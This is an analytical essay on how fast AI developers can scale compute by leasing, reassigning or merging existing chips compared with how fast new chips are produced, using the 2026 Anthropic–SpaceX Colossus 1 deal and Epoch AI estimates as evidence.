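# Compute scaling speed and compute production speed as limits on AI progress

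## What it means to scale compute and to produce compute

In AI, "compute" means the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. A developer can get more of it by taking over chips that are already in operation, which can take weeks, or by waiting for new chips to be made and put into service, which can take years. Anyone forecasting sudden AI progress has to judge which of these a developer would depend on.

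A deal from the spring of 2026 shows that a company can scale its compute much faster than new compute is produced. On 6 May, as Axios reported in *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put the gain at over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, "within the month". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), reported the terms from the companies' filings. Anthropic would pay a reduced fee during a ramp-up in May and June, then $1.25 billion a month, and could leave at three months' notice. The deal added no compute to the world's total. Colossus 1 was already the largest AI data centre in September 2024, according to Epoch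 AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Its owner could spare it because "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2", as Elon Musk put it in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic's announcement also lists an agreement with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts of capacity, which only starts to come online in 2027.

Compute scaling speed is how fast one developer or training run can increase the compute it uses, from any source. Compute production speed is how fast the world's total AI compute grows through new chips in working data centres. That total, called the compute stock, is all AI chips in operation at a given time, weighted by performance. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's compute jumped without a change in the compute stock.

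The question of which speed matters more came up in a 2025 exchange about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued that a new kind of algorithm, unlike today's large language models (LLMs), could go from its first impressive results to superintelligence with very little further research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that early versions would use compute inefficiently, so their developers could well be limited by how fast they could scale up compute or how fast humanity could produce more. He expected scaling up to be fairly quick, especially if the data centres for LLMs were still there, but thought producing more could be much slower.

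### What the chips do, and how to count them

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until the model performs well. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Experiments are trial runs, at various sizes, that researchers use to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* lists three uses of compute before the final run: experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. All these uses compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute use at about half for research and training and half for inference.

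A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 25 times as many.

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of compute. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a fleet of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip. Epoch AI (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's rate, then multiplying by the number of chips. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch compares 16-bit rates. One Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e. The 220,000 GPUs of Colossus 1 equal about 300,000 H100e because some are newer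 and faster than the H100. The unit measures peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two fleets with the same H100e can differ in how well they suit a particular job.

### The accounting

Three identities connect these quantities. They hold by definition. What people can disagree about is how fast each factor can move.

> A developer's compute = its share of the compute stock × the compute stock

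The growth rates of the two factors multiply. Suppose the stock is 15 million H100e and a developer uses 10% of it, or 1.5 million. Over a year, the stock triples to 45 million and the developer's share rises by a third, to 13.3%. The developer then uses 6 million H100e, four times as much as before. These rates are close to the real ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold.

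Developers can increase their compute faster than the total stock grows only until they hold all of it. Epoch considers a simple case in which two developers together hold 20% of the stock and quadruple their compute each year while the stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. At that rate, they would hold everything less than a year later. The practical ceiling is probably well below 100%, because other users want the chips too. Epoch AI's older report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed that a company could obtain only 10% to 40% of the existing supply.

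Headroom is the factor by which a developer could multiply its compute by taking a larger share of the existing stock. It is at most one divided by the developer's present share, so a developer with 10% of the stock has a headroom of at most ten. It might use that up in a few months of deals, but it can only do so once. Another tenfold increase would then require the stock itself to grow tenfold, which takes a little over two years if the stock triples every year. At that rate, the stock grows by a factor of about 1.7 in six months.

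> Yearly additions to the stock = advanced wafers made × the fraction used for AI × performance per wafer

A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a chip factory, or fab, makes many chips at once. An advanced wafer is one made with the newest manufacturing processes. The identity uses the number of wafers because counting chips would overstate the improvement in newer generations. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* gives about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second for an H100 and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for its successor, Blackwell. But a Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon where the H100 has one, so the gain per piece is only about 25%.

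Here too the growth rates multiply. If each year fabs made 20% more advanced wafers, the share used for AI rose by 60%, and performance per wafer rose by 30%, the compute added annually would grow 2.5-fold per year. That overall rate is realistic, but I chose the three individual rates only to produce it.

 

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new.

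The fraction used for AI also cannot exceed 100%. Once it reaches that limit, additions would grow by only 56% a year at the invented rates above. Wafer output and performance per wafer have no such ceiling, since the world can always build another fab or design a better chip, but doing either is slow. The fraction may also stall long before 100%, because besides logic silicon, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data, and a packaging process called CoWoS, which, as Epoch AI explains, attaches the logic and memory to a single base. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of advanced logic, Epoch AI estimates. Plenty of wafers are therefore left, but few of them can become AI chips until the packaging and memory makers expand.

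The stock of compute is the sum of each year's additions, minus whatever owners retire, so it changes more steadily than production. Epoch estimates that additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024 and that the stock tripled. If the 2024 additions count as one unit, these estimates are consistent with a stock of 1.35 units at the start of 2025 and 4.05 at the end. If chip makers repeated their 2025 output in 2026, the stock would still grow by two thirds. If they raised it 2.5-fold, the stock would grow by a factor of about 2.7. The stock therefore keeps growing, though more slowly, when production stops growing, and a surge in production takes time to show up in the stock.

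> A training run (in FLOP) = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest to waiting for data, communicating with one another and breakdowns. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives an example: 100 H100s, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 30% utilisation, perform about 10²³ FLOP in two months. For GPT-4, *Slowdown After 2028* gives a figure of about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, with a combined peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Utilisation of 35% lengthens the training run from 32 days at peak speed to three months.

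Of the four factors, the number of chips has the most room to grow quickly. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, and training time is limited too. Epoch's older report assumed runs of two to nine months, so extending a three-month run to nine months would only triple its compute. For Colossus 1, the identity gives about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP over three months at 30% utilisation, somewhat more than Grok 4 took. This is a theoretical figure, and the cluster's mix of GPU types could well lower its utilisation. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used to train Grok*, from Tom's Hardware, suggests that this mix may be a key reason why Musk leased the cluster out. The "couldn't" in the title looks too strong, given that xAI built Colossus to train Grok 3.

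A training run's compute can also grow faster than its developer's total compute if the developer moves chips from inference or experiments. According to Epoch, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's total compute grew fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock grew threefold in 2025. The periods differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, a run can outgrow its developer's total compute, or a developer the world's stock, only by taking a larger share of it, and that share can't exceed 100%.

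### Three processes with three speeds

"Getting more compute" can mean reassigning chips that are already running, installing chips that have left the factory, or expanding the capacity to make chips.

Reassigning existing compute takes days to months. Small amounts are a routine purchase. Google Cloud takes reservations six hours to three days ahead, according to Epoch's piece on lead times, and cloud companies commonly rent out hundreds or low thousands of GPUs for weeks at a time, enough for a run of around 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer that wants a whole data centre has to negotiate with an owner who is willing to give it up. Heavy demand also raises prices, and Epoch reports that the hourly price of GPUs rose about 30% in 2026. Higher prices give owners money and a reason to order more chips, so fast scaling by one developer can raise production later, though it does little for production in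 the same month.

How long new chips take to install depends mostly on whether a building with power is ready for them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. If there is no building yet, Epoch's usual figure is one to two years, although xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days. Because of these delays, fewer chips are running than have been sold. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that about 16 million were running if installation lags sales by one quarter, or about 12 million if it lags by two. Installing such a backlog increases the amount of working compute without any new chip production.

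Expanding chip-making capacity takes years. Epoch estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for the machines, and that a new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years. C.C. Wei, who heads TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, gave a similar estimate on a 2026 earnings call. SemiWiki quotes him as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". If these estimates are right, the chips that reach data centres during a takeoff of a few months would come from fabs that companies had decided to build years before it began.

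## How much of the world's AI compute one developer can take over

Even the largest AI developer uses only about a tenth of the world's compute, so it could grow a good deal before it needed the world to make more chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 1.7 million of the 16 million or so H100e running at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% once the uncertainty about the total is included. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half. In September Epoch AI followed up with separate estimates for each of the five:

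| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
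| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The intervals are wide enough that DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI. Epoch does not break down the other 10 million or so H100e. The likely candidates it gives for using them are smaller LLM companies, people running openly available models, and non-language AI, such as image generation, robotics and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

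The table counts the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A developer that wants a larger share will therefore usually have to rent it from one of these five companies, most of which build competing models.

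### How Epoch turns power and money into chips

Developers rarely publish chip counts, so Epoch AI infers them. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this capacity to H100e. OpenAI ran mostly on Nvidia chips, so Epoch assumes that the capacity it added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. An H100, with its share of the server and network, draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore powers about 690 H100e of the older chip, 1,210 of the newer one, or a little over 900 of OpenAI's mix. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or also cooling and other overheads.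 Epoch gives a 90% probability that it covers only computing equipment. If it also covers overheads, OpenAI had just over a million H100e.

A developer's compute can also be estimated from its spending. Epoch infers from reported cloud bills that Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on compute at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100e-hour and 8,760 hours a year, that rents about 209,000 H100e. The same method, applied to the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power. The two estimates differ more for OpenAI at the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

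The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. The 2025 estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. It can be partly checked against Epoch's estimate that a single campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e. For Google and Meta, Epoch takes the chips that the parent company owns, removes those not yet running, and multiplies by the fraction it thinks the AI lab gets. Epoch admits that this fraction is largely guesswork.

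These estimates depend on the lag between a chip's sale and its first use. If the lag is two quarters instead of one, rough arithmetic with Epoch's inputs puts OpenAI at 12% and all five at about 45%. Dividing OpenAI's 1.74 million by the 12 million running under the longer lag gives 14.5%, but this is too high because fewer of OpenAI's chips would be the newest ones, which lowers its own total by up to a sixth. The running fleets of Google and Meta would be smaller too. The five still seem to have less than half under either lag, though not by much under the longer one.

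### The one-time gain

OpenAI's headroom at the end of 2025 was 16 million divided by 1.7 million, or about nine. Ryan Greenblatt has separately suggested that consolidation and acquiring existing hardware could give a one-time increase of up to about 10x. He thought this could keep a trend of threefold yearly growth going for two more years, which amounts to a ninefold increase.

OpenAI would have nine times as much compute if it took every AI chip in the world. If it could obtain at most 40% of the stock, the upper end of the range in Epoch's older report, it could grow its compute about 3.7-fold. Smaller developers have more room to grow. SpaceXAI could have grown about 26-fold, and a start-up with 10,000 H100e could in principle grow 1,600-fold, though it would run out of money or willing sellers long before it ran out of chips to buy.

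Headroom also shrinks whenever the leaders outgrow the world. In Epoch's example of two developers that quadruple their compute each year while the stock triples, their joint share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year:

> Share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

If the two developers' compute quadruples each year while the world's stock triples, their share of the stock doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. This strains the market for new chips first. Each year the developers add three times the compute they had, while the world adds only twice what it had, so their share of the new compute must be 1.5 times their share of the stock at the start of the year.

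| Year | Share of the stock at the start | Share of that year's new compute they need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% |

The first two rows resemble a forecast by Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI together are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40% to 50% in 2027. He counts gigawatts and Epoch counts H100e, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Patel is less sure about 2028. If both labs kept tripling their power capacity, they would need 70% to 80% of that year's additions, and he doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell that much.

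These projections depend on the small gap between the developers' growth rate and the stock's, and OpenAI's rate comes from only two years of data. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, its average since 2022 according to Epoch AI, the two developers' share would take 3.6 years to double. If it grew 2.5-fold, their share would double in a year and a half. If all five developers in the first table quadrupled their compute yearly while the stock tripled, their combined share would rise from 38% to 80% in about 2.6 years. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders hold most of the stock, another year of fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending, from perhaps $1 trillion.

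### Outbidding other users

The leading labs can pay more for a chip because they earn more from it. Patel puts the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, and says that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. SpaceX has taken advantage of this through its contract with Anthropic and an agreement, reported by Epoch AI, to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Epoch presumes that these are Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s (H100e). The price would then be about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year rentals in August 2025.

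Most compute sells for far less than three times the 2025 price. A typical cloud company has to sign a customer before it can borrow the money to build, so it agrees on a price well before the chips are running. Patel expects most deals to stay below $20 million per megawatt per year even at the end of 2027. SpaceX could charge more because it built first and had working chips to offer. Patel thinks Meta is putting itself in the same position. The premium these owners can charge roughly measures how much a developer will pay to avoid waiting for new capacity.

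When an owner has running chips and wants to sell, the transfer takes weeks, as it did with Colossus 1. Ordinary purchases take much longer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic linked its results that year to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeds what it has ordered, it buys short-term compute at a higher unit cost.

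The biggest obstacle is that other customers have already signed for most of the chips. Cloud contracts typically last five years and are hard to leave. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's plan to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the compute. Such a customer has little reason to give up its chips unless someone offers more than they are worth to it. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic is much easier to leave. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can also use the three-month exit clause, so Anthropic could lose this compute about as quickly as it got it.

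Price is the other obstacle. The 30% rise in GPU prices in 2026 is one sign of tight supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports another sign, which is that demand for tokens (the units of text that models read and write) appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Other users will not drop out easily because, as Patel points out, almost anyone can rent a rack of GPUs at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, run a free model such as Kimi on it and make a profit. He thinks the two labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take 70% of new compute in 2028.

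*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. That would rent roughly 10 million H100e for a year at the three-year rates of August 2025, but only 3.3 million at the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX. Renting on that scale would surely push the price up further.

### Mergers

A company can also buy another developer along with its compute. SpaceX has done this twice, first with xAI and then with Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. In May 2026 SpaceX held only an option to buy Cursor, and by September Epoch AI listed the purchase as complete, so the deal took a few months. It is unclear how much compute Cursor brought.

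Mergers among the leading labs would give one developer a limited gain, because each lab has a modest share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, only 1.7 times what OpenAI had alone. Combining all five labs would have given OpenAI 3.5 times its own compute. The compute acquired by buying a lab such as Anthropic would also be mostly rented, so the buyer would have to keep paying for it.

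Competition authorities could delay or block such a merger, and the target may not be for sale. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as keeping its founders in control for a long time through a special class of share. Buying the company would also be expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) cites reports that value it at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion.

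### Reassignment by a parent company

The parent companies of DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have large fleets of AI chips, and they use much of that compute for other work. In Epoch's median estimate, Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used 46% of that compute, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. If Google gave DeepMind all of it, DeepMind would have about 2.2 times as much compute. Meta's lab would have about 1.9 times as much if Meta did the same.

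In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". By Epoch's median estimates, the lab's compute grew fourfold that year, from 248,000 to 996,000 H100e. Most of the increase came from new chips, since Meta's running fleet tripled. The lab's share of the fleet rose only from 45% to 52%, and even that small shift is uncertain because both shares are partly guesses.

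A company could probably move its own chips from one job to another in days or weeks, but the existing jobs make a lot of money. Recommender systems support Meta's advertising business, which brings in over $200 billion a year, and in early 2025 Meta said most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Google uses about half its AI compute for its cloud business and can't easily take those chips back, because customers have contracts. Anthropic alone has committed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033. Google's deal with SpaceX suggests it would rather pay triple the old price for extra GPUs than take chips from customers or advertising, though it may also want some of the extra GPUs for its cloud customers.

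### Government direction

So far, governments have had more influence over who gets new chips than over who uses existing ones. The clearest case is the American restriction on chip exports to China. Patel estimates that China added 30% to 35% of the world's new compute in 2022 and now adds less than 10%, while the American share has risen from just under half to about 70%. He attributes part of the change to American investors, who are more willing to bet on start-ups. The shift took about four years and did not move any chips that were already running.

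In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 might work faster. It lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of others. A president could try to use it to reserve cloud capacity for one developer, but no public case shows whether that would work. Cloud companies and their customers would probably go to court, and an American order would have less force over data centres abroad. A government project that pooled the compute of the five American labs would have had 38% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

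### Moving chips inside a developer

A developer can also increase its research compute without taking any from others, by serving fewer customers. OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and products in 2025, so shutting down its products would have doubled its research compute. Patel describes a typical lab budget as 50% for research, 10% for developing the models it will release, and 40% for inference.

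One training run can grow by a larger factor, because it starts with a small share of the developer's compute. Patel says the main training phase of Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had around two gigawatts. In principle, Anthropic could have given that run ten times as much compute. But it would have had to coordinate clusters in many places, which is difficult, and Patel thinks labs often can't make good use of all their chips in one run.

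Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which suggests that Anthropic can move chips between jobs without new contracts. However, a developer doesn't always control the chips that run its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on a fleet that Epoch AI thinks may be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's, and OpenAI probably can't use those chips for research.

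There is good evidence that Anthropic moved towards research in 2026. Its accounts, as Tom's Hardware analyses them, give the following picture:

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
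| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |

The figures are in dollars, so they only approximate the use of chips, and "internal use" includes Claude doing work for Anthropic's own staff. The filing also says that customers wanted more compute than Anthropic had, so lack of demand doesn't explain their smaller share. Spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold, mostly because the whole budget grew by a factor of 3.8. The share of the budget spent on these uses grew by a factor of only 1.3.

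The evidence for OpenAI is less direct. Sacra, which compiles data on private companies, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. OpenAI's total compute spending was about $16 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If these figures are comparable, inference's share would fall from about half to 28%. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training.

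Patel believes the shift continued through the summer of 2026, because Anthropic kept adding compute while its revenue grew more slowly. This is weak evidence, since outsiders would see the same pattern if sales had weakened. Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter to stronger competition and models that users disliked, and mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

Taking compute away from customers is expensive. In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue. If it had moved a tenth of its total compute, worth about $0.9 billion, from customers to research, its research compute would have grown by 15%. At that average rate, it would have lost about $6 billion, more than a third of its revenue. The loss would probably have been smaller, because Anthropic could have dropped its least profitable work first. OpenAI's products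 earned about $13 billion in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), so closing them to double its research compute would have cost about that much for a full year.

As models improve, a lab loses more revenue when it moves compute from serving customers to training. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host Dwarkesh Patel imagines a lab with 20 gigawatts of compute that could earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt. Moving another 10% of its compute to training would then cost it $200 billion a year, and he doubts that shareholders would accept this. Dylan Patel expects the labs to do it anyway, because their boards think that better AI will be worth more than the lost sales. But income from customers also lets a lab outbid others for chips, and the lab must pay most of its compute bills even if it has no customers.

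## Whether existing LLM data centres can be reused for other training

Taking over a data centre adds useful compute only if the new user's programs run well on its machines. They usually do when one LLM developer replaces another, and Anthropic seems to have got its programs running well on Colossus 1 in under two months. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, also runs well on these machines. A very different algorithm might not, because AI chips reach their advertised speed on only one kind of arithmetic.

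### Anthropic's move into Colossus 1

SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists Nvidia H100, H200 and GB200 chips at Colossus 1. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), of SemiAnalysis, estimate that it has about 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 GB200s. An H200 has more and faster memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so it counts as one H100e. If each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, the site has about 276,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 300,000.

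The handover was quick. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that on the night before the 6 May announcement, xAI gave users two weeks' notice that it would shut down several Grok models. xAI may have been clearing the site, but the only evidence for this is the timing. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reproduces a 20 May post in which Anthropic's Tom Brown wrote that the company would also be "scaling up on GB200 capacity in Colossus 2 throughout June".

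SpaceX's accounts suggest that Anthropic was using a lot of this capacity by the end of June. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI revenue for April to June rose to $2.56 billion from $737 million a year earlier, and that SpaceX attributed the increase mainly to its cloud agreements. Google's rental did not start until October, so most of the $1.8 billion increase probably came from Anthropic. Two months at the full fee would have cost $2.5 billion, so the increase is consistent with a reduced fee during the ramp-up.

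The price Anthropic pays SpaceX is hard to compare with market rates because it covers part of Colossus 2 as well as Colossus 1, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted in a separate post by Willison (2026). The fee is $1.25 billion a month, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total over three years. If the fee covered only Colossus 1, it would be about $5.70 per H100e-hour. At the roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google agreed to pay, the same fee would rent about 380,000 H100e, 80,000 more than Colossus 1 holds.

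Anthropic evidently found the chips useful, because it kept renting more. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Tom's Hardware puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

Neither company's announcement mentions any work to adapt Claude to the site. Anthropic had probably done most of that work already. It was running Claude on Nvidia GPUs before the deal, and it has software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. That software took "years of significant investment to build", according to the prospectus that Forlini quotes. A developer that had only used Google's chips would need longer to switch to a data centre that uses Nvidia's.

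The rental is weaker evidence about training. Anthropic said the capacity would serve its Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, which means inference. Tom's Hardware argues that the mixed chips suit inference better because it doesn't need tight synchronisation. In ordinary training, every chip has to finish its part of a step before the next can start, so the GB200s would sit idle until the H100s finished. However, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described Colossus 1 in September 2025 as the largest single coherent cluster in full operation, excluding Google. Anthropic could also leave the GB200s out of a training run. The other 200,000 chips, at 30% utilisation for three months, would perform nearly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as training Grok 4 took.

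### What carries over, layer by layer

The table shows how much of an LLM data centre each kind of new user could keep using.

| Layer | Another developer's LLM | Large-scale reinforcement learning | A quite different algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| Chips | All of them | All of them, but it may need more ordinary processors | Fast only for large matrix multiplications |
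| Memory | All of it | All of it, though long attempts fill more of it | Possibly too small or too slow |
| Links within a rack | All of them | All of them | Useful if chips share data often |
| Links across the site | Enough at sites meant for training | Enough, since only part of the work needs them | Depends on how often chips share data |
| Links between sites | Enough only between well-connected sites | Often enough | Depends on how often sites share data |
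| Software | Little new work on a familiar make of chip | The same, plus software to run and score the tasks | Probably new low-level code |

Power and cooling equipment works for almost any program, as long as the chips stay in place. But training strains the electrical supply more than inference does, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. A site that has only run inference may need batteries or software to smooth out the swings in power demand.

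Links between chips get much slower with distance. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second to the seven other chips in its server, but only about 50 to the rest of the site. LLM developers therefore split individual layers of a model among neighbouring chips, because those chips have to exchange data constantly, and let distant chips work on separate examples. The slower links would soon limit a new algorithm in which every chip frequently receives data from every other chip.

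Reinforcement learning needs ordinary processors that LLM sites may lack, for instance to run the code a model writes when it attempts a programming task. These processors are easier to buy than AI chips, and they can be in another building because they only exchange text with the model.

The same AI chips can alternate between inference and training. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Anthropic was using a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips in a project called Rainier, mostly for inference. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day when customers needed more capacity. Research also leaves gaps in chip use. The Information describes training as "bursty" because researchers stop to study their results before deciding what to run next.

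Software is a bigger obstacle to running an unfamiliar algorithm on some chips than on others. Nvidia has been improving its CUDA software since 2006, and programmers can use it to run nearly any machine-learning algorithm on its GPUs, as Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon's big AI investment* explains. Making the algorithm run fast is harder. Fewer programmers have tested the software for competing chips. When Amazon's chip designers lent Anthropic a first-generation Trainium, an Anthropic employee took less than a weekend to find a flaw in the compiler, the program that turns an algorithm into instructions for the chip.

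### What AI chips are built for

Most of an LLM's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. One matrix holds some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the other holds data from the text the model is processing. The multiplication is dense, meaning that it uses nearly every number in the grids. It can also use low precision, with 8 or 16 bits per number, where a weather simulation might use 64.

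AI chips have circuits built for matrix multiplication, and an H100 needs them to reach 10¹⁵ operations a second. Without them, it performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations a second, or 15 times fewer. The H100e unit counts only the matrix circuits, so it overstates the compute available to an algorithm that can't use them.

Memory limits the speed as well. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory, so it has to do about 300 operations on each byte to keep the matrix circuits busy. Large matrices make this possible because each number takes part in many multiplications. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes 2*n*³ operations. At 2 bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6*n*² bytes, so:

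> Operations per byte = 2*n*³ ÷ 6*n*² = *n*/3

Matrices need about 900 rows and columns before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and those in a large LLM have thousands. An algorithm that works on small pieces of data, or uses each number only once, leaves most of the chip idle.

### Algorithms that fit the chips badly

A sparse algorithm uses only a few of its connections at a time, as the brain does. An H100 runs such an algorithm very inefficiently if the active connections are scattered unpredictably through memory. The chip reads at least 32 bytes at once, so most of each read is wasted when the program needs only one 2-byte number. In the worst case, it reads about 10¹¹ useful numbers a second and, with two operations on each, runs at about a five-thousandth of its peak speed.

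The developer could instead calculate every connection and discard the results it doesn't need. If one connection in a hundred mattered, this would waste 99% of the arithmetic but could still be about 50 times faster than looking up the scattered numbers, provided that many inputs shared the same weights. Sparsity does little harm when the active connections come in large blocks, as in the many LLMs that send each token through only a few of their dense blocks, called experts.

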